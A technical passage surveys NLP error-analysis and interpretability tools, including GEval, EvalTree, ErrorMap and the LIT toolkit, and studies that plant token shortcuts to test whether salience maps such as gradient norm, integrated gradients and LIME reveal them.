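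Their procedure, JANUS, routinely checks its findings on such a second half. It first shuffles each property at random across the questions to see how large a gap luck can produce. It then keeps only the properties whose gaps exceed those of these shuffled decoys, and finally requires a gap of at least 10 points in the same direction on the held-out half. The decoys were no improvement on the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method that sorts the p-values of L properties from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most qr/L, and keeps the first r properties. Here q is the share of false findings the user will accept. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors to remove any real pattern, JANUS still selected something in 23% of trials on the long-document data, and Benjamini-Hochberg did in 4.6%. The check on held-out data cut these rates to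 8.5% and 1.4%.

GEval users can do the same without new software by running the search on half of the test set, choosing a few suspect words and testing only those on the other half. However, each half contains fewer examples, which makes true differences harder to confirm. In simulations by Repantis and colleagues with about 150 examples in total, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 points in less than 10% of trials, and it reached 80% only when the difference was about 36 points. Translation test sets are larger, but "castle" appeared in only 23 sentences, so each half would have about a dozen. For a rare word, it makes more sense to collect or write new sentences that contain it.

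### Words that occur together

GEval tests each feature separately, so one fault can produce several entries in the results. Opening and closing brackets are both among the translator's ten worst features, with 52 sentences each. "Club" and "castle" both appear, probably because of the castle clubs. For a Polish name-recognition system, the top three of the 100 worst features all concern people's names. A word that causes no trouble itself can also rank high because it tends to appear beside a difficult one.

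GEval relies solely on the user to catch misleading results. Graliński and colleagues recommend filtering the test set for each interesting feature and reading the examples, which is usually enough to notice that two words come from the same sentences. Determining which word causes the failures, if either does, would require sentences that contain one word without the other.

PREMISE tries to remove the repetition automatically. It looks for the shortest description of which words occur in which examples, and adds a pattern only if doing so makes the description shorter. Suppose the four worst of the ten examples from before count as errors. Stating which three of the ten contain the word takes log₂ 120, or 6.9 bits. Once we know which examples are errors, stating which three of those four contain the word takes only 2 bits. The saving of 4.9 bits must be larger than the number of bits needed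 to state the pattern. A second word that always appears with the first can join the same pattern instead of taking up a separate line. Patterns can also contain alternatives, such as "what" together with any of "color", "colors" or "colour".

On the OntoNotes errors, PREMISE found 190 patterns, while Anchors, a method that explains one prediction at a time, produced about 4,100. A list of 190 is still long, but some of the patterns quickly revealed faults in the test data. The names "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel" went with errors because OntoNotes includes Bible passages in which nobody had labelled any names. Hedderich and colleagues also searched for patterns that go with correct answers, which GEval's list of worst features leaves out. They found that a system that answers questions about pictures did suspiciously well on questions about the time on a clock. The system's vocabulary was too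 small to include the times, so the expected answer was usually the marker for an unknown word, and the system got credit for producing that marker.

### Unfair scores for single sentences

The search depends on accurate scores for individual items. BLEU counts matching runs of up to four words over a whole test set, so when it is applied to a single sentence, even a good translation gets zero if it has no matching run of four. Graliński and colleagues therefore advise against using BLEU to find the hardest sentence. They argue that it may still contain enough information to find troublesome words, since the unfairness partly averages out over many sentences, and they offer GLEU as an alternative. They seem to have used GLEU themselves, because the paper's figures for the Edinburgh system are labelled as drops in BLEU but match the output of a command that uses GLEU.

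GLEU has a similar weakness. It gives zero to some of the basic translator's good output, among others "Bulgarian prison guards protest nationwide", a headline that the reference words differently, and "E-Books", where the reference has "E-books". Averaging won't remove this unfairness if it is tied to a word. Some words have many good translations, so sentences containing them will differ from the reference more often, and GEval will list those words although the model has done nothing wrong. The fault may therefore lie in the metric, as well as in the test set, the processing or the model.

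### Having a language model name the failures

After 2019, GEval developed mainly as a scoring program for competitions. The later README from Gonito describes an added option that estimates the uncertainty of an overall score by recalculating it on random resamples of the test set. Research on finding failures took other approaches. According to the short history in *BehaviorBox* (2025), the first automatic slice finders needed datasets with ready-made categories, and later ones grouped examples by their embeddings, mostly for images. *BehaviorBox* looks for fine-grained differences in how well two language models predict text. Several recent methods use a language model to describe the categories.

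In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a language model to describe the ability each test question requires. A program turns the descriptions into embeddings, groups similar ones, and repeatedly divides each group to form a tree, with broad abilities near the top and single questions at the ends. The language model then names each branch. Using the tree, the researchers found that GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly answered 75.1% of competition maths questions about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to analyse geometry, although no single word would pick out either group.

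EvalTree uses a binomial test to decide which branches are weak. For example, suppose the user sets the limit at 60% and a model gets 7 out of 20 questions right on a branch. A model that really scores 60% would get so few right only about 2% of the time. EvalTree reports a branch only if its larger sub-branches are weak too, since otherwise the problem probably lies in one of them. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't correct for testing many branches, and they leave the user to choose a stricter limit. They do check the weaknesses they find on separate questions, and they repeated their retraining experiment with five random seeds. Practice questions aimed at the weaknesses raised accuracy on the maths test 2.5 times as much as general maths questions did.

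EvalTree can also expose a bad test. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked well below much weaker models on a branch about ethical and inclusive communication. Many of the questions in that branch were toxic requests, and voters preferred models that complied over models that refused. As with "Pope", the low score came from the human judgments used as the standard.

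In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) start with the wrong answers instead. A language model compares each one with the reference and with other models' correct answers, finds the first serious mistake and gives it a short label. Merging the labels from about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets produced 17 categories. One of the most common was leaving out something the question asked for, which they consider neglected in research. On three benchmarks meant to require difficult reasoning or knowledge, about 44% of the errors were slips, such as miscounting or missing elements, that had little to do with reasoning.

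Their checks on the categories are fairly weak. A second language model agreed with the assigned category 92% of the time, but it only had to choose between that category and a random one, so guessing would have scored 50%. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about a given text, uses a more demanding check. It built eight categories of error from the comments of one model, Qwen3.5-27B, then repeated the procedure with Gemma-4-31B. The two models produced much the same categories but differed in how many errors they put into each, so the category names are more reliable than the percentages.

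ErrorMap's counts also lack a comparison that GEval always makes, between examples that have a feature and those that don't. ErrorMap reads only failures, so it can show that many wrong answers omit something, but not how many answers marked correct do the same. But GEval can only find what shows up in words or simple measurements. If a model misreads questions in many different wordings, GEval could miss the problem completely, while a language model reading the answers might well recognise the common mistake.

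Word features are better at catching faults in small details of the text. EvalTree builds its categories from the questions, so it could not have connected the quotation-mark bug with the marks in the output. If ErrorMap had detected the bug among more serious mistranslations, it would probably have classed it as a formatting error. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also left out many classification and name-extraction tasks, the kinds used in GEval's tweet and FLAIR cases, because a bare label gives the analysing model too little to interpret. GEval needs no language model and produces the same list each time. It also takes much less computation than ErrorMap, which uses about as much as the original evaluation.

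People can also do some of the naming. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) used a program to group a toxicity classifier's errors and ask an annotator whether selected examples shared the same pattern of mistake. On several slices, the method worked well with 2 to 10% of the answers a full check would have required.

A user could combine the approaches by adding a column of categories written by a language model to GEval's input file. GEval accepts files with several columns and labels each word with its column, so it could rank the categories together with the ordinary words. The language model would have to assign the categories without knowing which answers were wrong. Otherwise it might call a question "confusing" because the tested model had failed on it, and GEval would then find a strong link between confusing questions and failure.

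## How plug-in components fit together

GEval can take an extra column of categories because it treats everything as text in a table. LIT has to connect much more varied parts. A classifier returns a probability for each label, a translation model returns a sentence, and a name-recognition model returns positions in the text. If every analysis method needed its own code for every model, five models and eight methods would need 40 pieces of connecting code. If they all followed a contract, a fixed set of rules about what each part must provide, each model and method would need only one piece, for a total of 13.

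LIT's contract is the spec, which lists the fields of a dataset or model and gives each one a type. PAIR's *LIT Python API* explains that the types are necessary because LIT's server and browser page exchange data as JSON, a simple text format that doesn't record what a value represents. In JSON, three probabilities look the same as an embedding of three numbers, and a film review looks the same as a label.

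### The server and its components

LIT's Python server has five kinds of component, each written as a small class. A dataset contains a list of examples and their spec. A model has a `predict()` function and specs for the inputs it needs and the outputs it returns. An interpreter takes some examples and a model and computes something about them, such as a salience map, which colours the input to show each token's estimated importance. Generators are interpreters that return new examples, and metrics are interpreters that return summary scores for a group of examples.

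The server is "stateless" in the sense that it keeps no record of what the user has selected or which panels are open. The browser page keeps that record and sends the relevant examples with each request, so a component only has to turn inputs into outputs. This design would otherwise run the model again at every click, so the server caches predictions. If a user looks at a review in the confusion matrix and then in the metrics table, the model processes it only once.

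LIT can save its cache to disk and reload it later, and PAIR's *Frontend Developer Guide* warns developers to delete the old files after changing the model. A developer who retrains a model to fix a failure mode and forgets to delete them may see the old mistakes and conclude that the fix failed. The server also keeps in memory any text that users type into the page. According to PAIR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the default server has no access controls, so anyone with its address can read the loaded data and query the model.

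### A textual entailment example

Textual entailment is the task of deciding whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The possible labels are "entailment", "neutral" (the premise doesn't settle the matter) and "contradiction". PAIR's documentation works through a record from MultiNLI, a standard dataset for the task:

| Field | Type | Value | Where the spec lists it |
|---|---|---|---|
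| premise | Text | Buffet and a la carte available. | Dataset, model input |
| hypothesis | Text | It has a buffet. | Dataset, model input |
| label | Category | entailment | Dataset |
| genre | Category | travel | Dataset |
| probas | Class probabilities | 0.967, 0.024, 0.009 | Model output |

LIT first checks that the dataset has every field the model requires. Both fields are there, so LIT runs the model, which returns the three probabilities. To calculate accuracy, the metric component searches the model's output spec for a field of class probabilities and finds `probas`. That field's `vocab` attribute lists the labels in the same order as the probabilities, so the highest probability, 0.967, belongs to "entailment". Another attribute, `parent`, names the dataset field that holds the right answer, in this case `label`. That field also contains "entailment", so the metric counts the prediction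 as correct.

Without `parent`, it would be unclear whether the metric should compare predictions with `label` or `genre`, since both are categories. A model that also predicted the genre could have a second output field with `genre` as its parent, and LIT would score the two fields separately. The entailment model does not use the genre, but users can still slice the results by it. Tenney and colleagues show LIT's metrics table with a separate accuracy for each genre.

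These checks cover names and types, but they can't confirm that the developer has described the model correctly. If the developer lists the labels in reverse order, for example, LIT will read 0.967 as the probability of "contradiction" and mark a correct prediction wrong. LIT's optional validation step, which compares the first example, a 5% sample or all the data with the specs, won't catch this error because three probabilities are valid in either order. If a newly connected model scores surprisingly badly, it is worth checking a few easy examples before searching for failure modes.

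### What each view needs

Each view in the browser has a function that reads the specs and determines whether the view can work. The analysis components have similar checks. Google PAIR list the requirements, of which these are the main ones for text models:

| What the model supplies | What becomes available |
|---|---|
| Class probabilities or a numerical score | LIME, and a generator that deletes tokens to change the prediction |
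| A prediction whose `parent` names the right answer | Metrics such as accuracy |
| One embedding for each example | Embedding projector |
| Tokens and attention weights | Attention view |
| Tokens and their gradients | The simplest gradient-based salience map |
| Tokens, gradients and token embeddings | A map that also separates support from opposition |
| Tokens, gradients and token embeddings, with the option of feeding in altered embeddings and a target label | Integrated gradients |
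| Token gradients and the model's whole table of embeddings | HotFlip, a generator that swaps tokens to change the prediction |

A gradient field also needs an `align` attribute, which names the token list it belongs to. The entailment model can return one list for the premise and another for the hypothesis, and `align` prevents LIT from colouring the words of one with the gradients of the other.

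LIT hides views that don't apply, so panels can appear, vanish or move when a user switches between models. A panel may also be missing because the spec is incomplete. For example, if a developer's code calculates embeddings but the output spec omits them, the projector will not appear. LIT runs its compatibility checks automatically when the server starts, but not when someone uses a component alone in a notebook. In that case, PAIR advise calling the checks by hand.

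### Adding a model, a metric or a generator

A developer connects the entailment model by writing a short script with two classes. The dataset class reads a file, copies four columns into a list and declares their types. PAIR's version of this class is about 20 lines long. The model class loads the model, declares its inputs and outputs, and implements `predict()`. This function usually takes the most work because it has to convert LIT's records into the model's input format and convert the results back. The script then passes both classes to the server, which can hold several models and datasets at once. If a dataset's text field is named "document" and the model requires "text", one line of code renames the field.

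To add a metric, a developer writes two functions. One specifies which type of output the metric applies to, and the other receives the correct answers and the predictions and returns one or more named numbers. For instance, to measure how often the entailment model answers "contradiction" when the right answer is "neutral", the second function would count these cases and divide by the number of neutral examples. LIT finds the correct answers through `parent` and adds the result to the metrics table.

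A generator receives a list of examples and returns a list of new examples for each one. One that tests negation could turn "It has a buffet" into "It has no buffet". It would also have to change the label to "contradiction", because LIT would count a correct prediction as an error if the old label were copied. Users can correct labels by hand before adding the new examples to the dataset. The developer describes any generator settings with the same types used for the data, and LIT builds a form from them, with a slider for a number and a drop-down menu for a category.

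New kinds of display are harder to add. An interpreter can return any kind of data, but the browser needs a view that can draw it. A new way of scoring tokens can use the existing salience view, but an explanation in another form, such as a tree of phrases, would need a new view written in TypeScript. PAIR offer only "best effort" support for custom views and describe that side of LIT as less mature than the Python side.

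### Working from saved predictions

`StaticPredictions` replaces the model with a lookup table of saved outputs. The server can normally run the model on an example that is not in its cache, but a lookup table cannot produce new outputs. If a user changes "It has a buffet" to "It has a bar", the table has no output for the new sentence. Edited inputs, automatic counterfactuals and LIME therefore do not work.

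Browsing and slicing still work. The simpler gradient maps should too if somebody saved the gradients, since LIT only does arithmetic on them. Integrated gradients would not work, because it runs the model on altered embeddings. Saving gradients also takes a lot of space. For 10,000 examples of 30 tokens each, with 768 four-byte numbers per token, the gradients would fill about 0.9 gigabytes, compared with 120 kilobytes for three probabilities per example.

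### How GEval handles new metrics

GEval has a much narrower interface, consisting of files with one example per line and a metric to score them. Higher numbers must mean better results, so a developer has to reverse the sign of an error measure. In LIT, a metric's spec records whether high, low or near-zero values are good. Graliński and colleagues require a GEval metric to work for a test set of any size, including a single example. GEval can therefore automatically use any new metric to score individual examples, rank them and find words associated with failure. In LIT, a new metric works on every slice, but the user still has to choose the slices.

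However, some metrics mean little for a single example. Graliński and colleagues list normalised mutual information among GEval's metrics. It measures how well two groupings of the same examples agree, so it needs more than one example. Correlation also needs more than one pair of numbers. LIT's standard metrics for numerical scores include two correlations, but LIT avoids this problem by calculating them over groups of examples. A new GEval metric also has to be written in Haskell, which few people in machine learning use.

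### The cost of working with every framework

Neural network frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow can calculate gradients automatically, but each does so in its own way. LIT avoids these differences by exchanging only ordinary Python data and arrays of numbers with the model, so the developer must write the gradient code inside `predict()`. For integrated gradients, LIT prepares a series of altered embeddings and sends them to the model. The developer's code must then skip the model's usual step of turning tokens into embeddings, run the rest of the model on the altered embeddings and return the gradients.

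AllenNLP Interpret takes the opposite approach and works only with models built in AllenNLP, a library based on PyTorch. It relies on two features that these models share (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019). Every model can calculate a loss, a measure of how far its prediction is from a given label, and every model turns tokens into embeddings through the same kind of component. The toolkit runs the model, treats its prediction as the correct label and calculates the loss. It then works backwards through the network and collects the gradients at the embedding component. For a new classification model, the developer writes about three lines of code to turn the prediction into a label. Once they had the basic gradient method, Wallace and colleagues needed about ten lines to add SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs.

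Captum, from Facebook AI, works with any PyTorch model and includes integrated gradients and many similar methods. It can also spread a calculation across several graphics processors, or split it into smaller pieces so that it doesn't run out of memory. In *Captum*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020) ran integrated gradients with 2,990 steps on one picture, which took 41.6 seconds on one processor and 15.1 seconds on eight. With LIT, whoever connects the model would have to handle much of this.

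LIT's approach also makes mistakes harder to notice. The developer chooses which number to take the gradient of, for example the score of the predicted label or its probability. If two developers choose differently, their models' salience maps may differ even when the models behave alike. An error in the gradient code can produce a plausible but wrong map, and LIT will display it as long as the array has the right shape. Such errors are less likely in AllenNLP Interpret because all its models share the code that collects the gradients.

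Captum is probably the better choice for a team that has one PyTorch model and wants only gradient-based explanations. LIT makes more sense for comparing models from different frameworks, or for moving between explanations, slices and edited inputs. It also doesn't depend on the future of any one framework. Using LIT takes little extra work for many common models, because its examples include ready-made code for models from Hugging Face's Transformers library, some of it with support for integrated gradients. A developer could also write a LIT interpreter that calls Captum. The interpreter would work only with PyTorch models, but the rest of LIT would be unaffected.

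### Remote models and commercial APIs

If a model runs on a remote server, the model class sends the examples over the network and converts the replies. PAIR provides a version that sends several requests at once. Remote hosting is useful when a model is too large for the user's machine, or when two models can't share a process because one needs TensorFlow 1 and the other TensorFlow 2. If the user controls the remote server, it can return gradients, embeddings and attention weights just as a local model would.

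When a commercial API (a service that lets programs query a company's model) returns only text, users can still test edited inputs, but LIME is harder to use because LIT's version needs a probability or score. The developer could extract the word "entailment" from the reply and assign it a probability of 1, but LIME would then detect nothing unless removing words changed the label. The developer could instead send each input several times and use the share of "entailment" replies as the probability, but a single salience map would take 4,000 calls with 200 altered inputs and 20 replies for each. If the API returns probabilities for its output tokens, the developer can often use those instead.

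Some companies also sell embeddings, usually from a separate model. LIT would plot these without raising an error, but the plot would show which texts the embedding model represents as similar, and the model under test might group them quite differently.

The number of calls can be a problem even without LIME, because LIT needs predictions for the whole dataset when the page loads. A dataset of 10,000 examples needs 10,000 paid requests before the user has looked at anything, so starting with a random sample is sensible. Saved predictions can also go out of date without warning if the company updates its model.

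The release notes for LIT 1.3, reproduced on SourceForge, list Gemini among the models that people can study with LIT's prompt-debugging tools. Gemini is Google's commercial model, and its weights are not public, unlike those of the models that work with sequence salience without extra code. Users can presumably inspect Gemini's answers and try different prompts in LIT, but they can't get gradient-based salience maps.

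## Salience maps and whether they show what the model used

For the negative film review "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", the salience maps that Tenney and colleagues made in LIT highlight "not" and "ultimate" as important to the prediction. Developers often use such maps to look for shortcuts, which are rules a model has learned from its training data that fail when the data change slightly. Metrics can fail to reveal a shortcut. If a classifier relies on an actor's name instead of the reviewer's opinion, and the test set contains the same link between name and verdict, its answers will be right and there will be no low scores to investigate with GEval.

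The map of the gangster review is plausible because it highlights "not" and "ultimate", the words most people would use to explain the verdict. A map is faithful if it reflects what the model used, and a plausible map may not be faithful. If the model had relied on the word "movie", a faithful map would look odd because it would highlight that word, while the plausible map would hide the fault. A faithful map is therefore more useful for debugging than a plausible one. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a framework for comparing explanation methods, measures the two properties separately.

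### Four ways to calculate the scores

LIT has four salience methods for text classifiers. In the formulas below, f is the model's score for one label, xᵢ is the embedding of token i, and gᵢ is the gradient of f with respect to xᵢ, a vector of the same length as xᵢ. The user can choose the label. For "this movie was terrible!", choosing "positive" shows which words would push the model towards a positive prediction.

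Gradient norm is the simplest:

sᵢ = ‖gᵢ‖ = √(gᵢ₁² + gᵢ₂² + …)

A token's gradient norm is how fast the model's score would change if the token's embedding moved slightly in the most sensitive direction. It is never negative, so it can't show whether the token counts for or against the label. Computing it takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the model.

Gradient times input costs the same but also needs the embeddings. It multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the results:

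sᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ

A positive score suggests that the token supports the label, and a negative score suggests that the prediction would be stronger without it. Gradient norm and gradient times input can give very different results for the same token. For example, a token with the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient (3, −6) has a gradient norm of about 6.7, but its gradient times input is 6 − 6 = 0.

Both methods consider only tiny changes to the input, which is misleading when the model's score has levelled off. Imagine an embedding with a single number, and a model whose score rises in step with that number up to 1 and then stays flat. At 2 the gradient is zero, so both methods give the token a score of zero, although the model's whole score depends on it. Integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a neutral baseline b, such as all zeros, and moving towards the real input in m steps:

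sᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ gᵢ(b + (k/m)(x − b)), for k = 1 to m

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full difference between the model's scores at the input and at the baseline. With enough steps, the tokens' scores always add up to this difference. The method requires computing a gradient at every step, often 100 or more times, and a model that accepts altered embeddings.

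LIME uses no gradients. It makes many copies of the input with random tokens removed or masked, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple formula to the results:

f(copy) ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Here zᵢ is 1 if the copy keeps token i and 0 if it doesn't, and the weight wᵢ is the token's salience. Copies closer to the original count for more. Because the copies are random, a second run can give a different map, a known weakness that *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) mentions. Google PAIR warn that LIME is noisier on long inputs and recommend using more copies, which makes it slower. The formula also can't express that two words matter only together. If a model outputs "positive" only when both of two tokens are present, and LIME gives equal weight to the four ways of keeping or removing them, each token gets a weight of 0.5, as if it contributed half the score by itself.

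LIT can also display attention weights, which differ from salience maps. They show how much one token draws on another, but not what information passed between the two or whether it affected the prediction. The smaller standard version of BERT has 144 separate sets of these weights (12 layers with 12 attention "heads" each). Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) warn in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* that attention scores alone can mislead people looking for shortcuts, because redundant information can bias those scores.

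### One token, three different answers

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, applied all four methods to a BERT classifier's prediction for a film review containing the word "eastwood". Gradient norm gave this token the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. Some of the disagreement may be about direction, since the lowest score in a signed method can be a large negative one, meaning that the token counted strongly against the prediction. Even so, a developer who suspected that the model relied on names in the reviews would find evidence both for and against this.

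It is hard to say which map is right, because nobody knows what the model used. One common check removes the highest-scoring tokens and measures how far the prediction drops. Another keeps only those tokens and measures how much of the prediction remains. A third tests whether the scores add up to the change in the model's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, points out that these checks are not equivalent and that some methods, including integrated gradients, pass the third automatically.

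Removing words also creates broken sentences of a kind the model may never have seen. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this problem by defining scores as faithful only if they predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when the input changes, and if training has prepared the model for that kind of change. Neither family of methods meets this definition. Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, which may not predict the effect of deleting a word, and methods like LIME depend on inputs unlike the training data.

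### Planting a shortcut to find out

Bastings and colleagues avoided the problem by training models on a rule they had invented, so that they knew which tokens mattered. They used three kinds of rule:

- With a single token, one special token always means label 0 and another always means label 1.
- With a token in context, those tokens determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
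- With an ordered pair, two special tokens both appear, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The researchers copied real examples, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label according to the rule, regardless of the rest of the text. These additions made each dataset 20% larger. For the two rules that involve a pair of tokens, they also added single special tokens to some of the original examples without changing the labels, so that a special token did not always mean that an example was artificial.

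Two checks established that a model had learned the rule. First, a model trained on the enlarged data had to score close to 100% on a test set in which every example followed the rule. The LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, averaged 99.95%, and BERT averaged 99.91%. Second, a model trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same test, no better than guessing, so nothing else in the texts revealed the answer. The enlarged data lowered average accuracy on the ordinary test sets by at most 0.6 points, so the models could still do the original task.

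The first measure of a salience method is precision at k. If the rule involves k tokens, this is the share of them that appear among the k highest-scoring tokens, averaged over all examples. The second is mean rank, which is how far down the list you must go to find all of them. If a map ranks one of two planted tokens first and the other 40th, precision is 0.5 and the rank is 40.

The table gives precision for the main settings. Each cell lists the values for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair, in that order. SST-2 contains sentences of about 20 tokens from film reviews, IMDB contains film reviews about ten times as long, and Toxicity contains Wikipedia comments, 9% of which are toxic.

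| Model | Method and setting | SST-2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient norm | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| BERT | Mean of the gradient | 0.41 / 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.41 / 0.45 / 0.44 |
| BERT | Gradient times input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
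| BERT | Integrated gradients, mask baseline, raw scores, 1,000 steps | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.70 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients, mask baseline, probabilities, 1,000 steps | 0.48 / 0.48 / 0.56 | 0.80 / 0.47 / 0.48 | 0.28 / 0.29 / 0.29 |
| BERT | LIME, 100 copies | 0.89 / 0.80 / 0.71 | 0.91 / 0.62 / 0.44 | 0.67 / 0.54 / 0.51 |
| BERT | LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.78 |
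| LSTM | Gradient norm | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.56 |
| LSTM | Gradient times input | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.68 / 0.88 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients, zero baseline, raw scores, 1,000 steps | 1.00 / 0.72 / 0.83 | 1.00 / 0.67 / 0.79 | 1.00 / 0.95 / 0.95 |
| LSTM | LIME, 3,000 copies | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.66 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.85 / 0.66 |
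| LSTM | Random order | 0.06 / 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.00 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.03 / 0.07 / 0.06 |

For BERT, gradient norm is clearly the best method, although some earlier researchers had dismissed it because its scores have no sign. In its documentation, PAIR calls integrated gradients "more robust" and suggests it may give better results than the two simpler methods, gradient norm and gradient times input. With a mask baseline and raw scores, integrated gradients matched or beat gradient times input on every BERT test, but it never beat gradient norm and usually did much worse.

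No method was best for both models. Gradient norm usually found only one of the two planted tokens in the LSTM, where gradient times input did much better. The researchers suspect that BERT's residual connections, which carry information directly past each layer, make its gradients less noisy. Methods that did well with a single token didn't always do well with a pair. On IMDB with the LSTM, gradient times input fell from 1.00 for the single token to 0.35 for the token in context. Its mean rank there was 212, worse than the 161 for a random order. Presumably one of the two tokens tended to get a negative score, which would put it near the bottom of the list.

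Small choices of settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Taking the mean of the gradient's values instead of the norm ruined the results for BERT, probably because positive and negative values cancel out. Integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline and on whether it used the model's raw score or the probability derived from it, but going from 100 to 1,000 steps made little difference. LIME improved a lot between 100 and 1,000 copies and only slightly after that. It generally worked better when it replaced words with the token for unknown words (the version in the table) than with BERT's mask token. BERT's training on the task had included the unknown-word token but not the mask token, which fits the requirement that training should prepare a model for the changes an explanation depends on.

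Gradient norm is therefore a good first choice for a BERT classifier in LIT, since it takes less code than the other gradient-based methods. If the model can't return gradients, LIME is the natural choice because it needs no extra code, preferably with at least 1,000 altered copies of the input. For other types of model, repeating the test with a planted shortcut is worthwhile. Each result comes from a single trained model, so small differences between methods may not mean much.

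### What planted tokens leave out

The study covers only shortcuts made of words. A textual entailment model may answer "entailment" whenever most of the words in the hypothesis also occur in the premise. A salience map might highlight some of those words, but it can't mark the overlap between the two texts, which is the actual shortcut. Nor can it mark the length of a text, which a model may also rely on. Bastings and colleagues chose word-based rules partly because they are well suited to highlighting, and they doubt that people could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen maps.

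The planted tokens were also unusually easy to find because they always determined the label, whereas a real cue such as an actor's name may only make one label more likely. The researchers also knew which tokens to look for. Precision measures whether the right token is near the top of the list, but a developer who doesn't know the shortcut still has to recognise it among other highlighted words. A method's success with the three planted rules is no evidence that it would find other kinds of shortcut.

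Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied that situation with image models. They trained models to rely on a spurious signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) when estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading knee X-rays or recognising dog breeds. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to an image made it switch to the associated label more than 85% of the time. Normal models switched less than 10% of the time.

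They then scored the visual similarity between salience maps, with 1 meaning identical. When faulty models saw the tag, their maps scored 0.47 to 0.88 on average against an ideal map that highlights only the tag. But the maps of normal models, which ignored the tag, also scored 0.41 to 0.81 against that ideal map, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence that the model used it. *Feature salience* (2026), which compares image models trained with and without a misleading watermark, likewise concludes that explanations depend more on how conspicuous a feature is than on how informative it is for the task.

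When an image had no tag, the maps had nothing to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert a user who didn't know about the tag. The evidence is a little less clear, because for three of the four methods, the faulty and normal models' maps of untagged images had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42, which is mostly weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb. However, two separately trained models could easily produce different maps for other reasons, and a developer normally has no faultless copy for comparison.

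In one study, 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Those who had not been warned about possible false cues gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation and 4 without one. The explanations seem to have made them somewhat more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Among participants who had been warned, only those using TCAV, a method that tests for a named concept, rejected the model, with a median of 2, while those using salience maps gave it a median of 3.

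These results may not transfer fully to text, where a reader can look at every highlighted word. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanations from models with and without a false cue, and argues that some methods may detect unknown cues after all. Still, the safest use of a salience map is to check for a cue the developer already suspects, on inputs that contain it.

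*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gets its suspected shortcuts from a language model, which proposes patterns in the training texts and writes each as a line of code that can be true or false of any text. The patterns can involve word overlap as well as single words. A program keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. It then has a language model edit examples to remove each pattern without changing the correct answer, and measures whether the classifier's prediction changes. On MultiNLI, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested and RoBERTa, a related model, on six. On film reviews, the program found patterns in the data but none that the model used. Finding a pattern in the data is therefore not enough to show that the model uses it, and the method also misses any pattern the language model does not propose.

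### Newer tests with more realistic shortcuts

Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews and planted less obvious shortcuts, actors' names, in the training data. They put one "good" actor's name into positive reviews and one "bad" actor's name into negative reviews, in only 0.3% of the data. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the bad actor's name replaced the original, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% with the good actor's name. They then measured how well each method's scores distinguished the planted name from random names. LIME did better than integrated gradients, which agrees with the BERT results above. Their own method, which traces the work of individual attention heads back to the input tokens, was about as good as LIME on one measure and better on another. It needed one run of the model per example, compared with 3,000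 for LIME. They did not test gradient norm, and they specified which names to compare, so the experiment doesn't show that a person would have noticed the actor.

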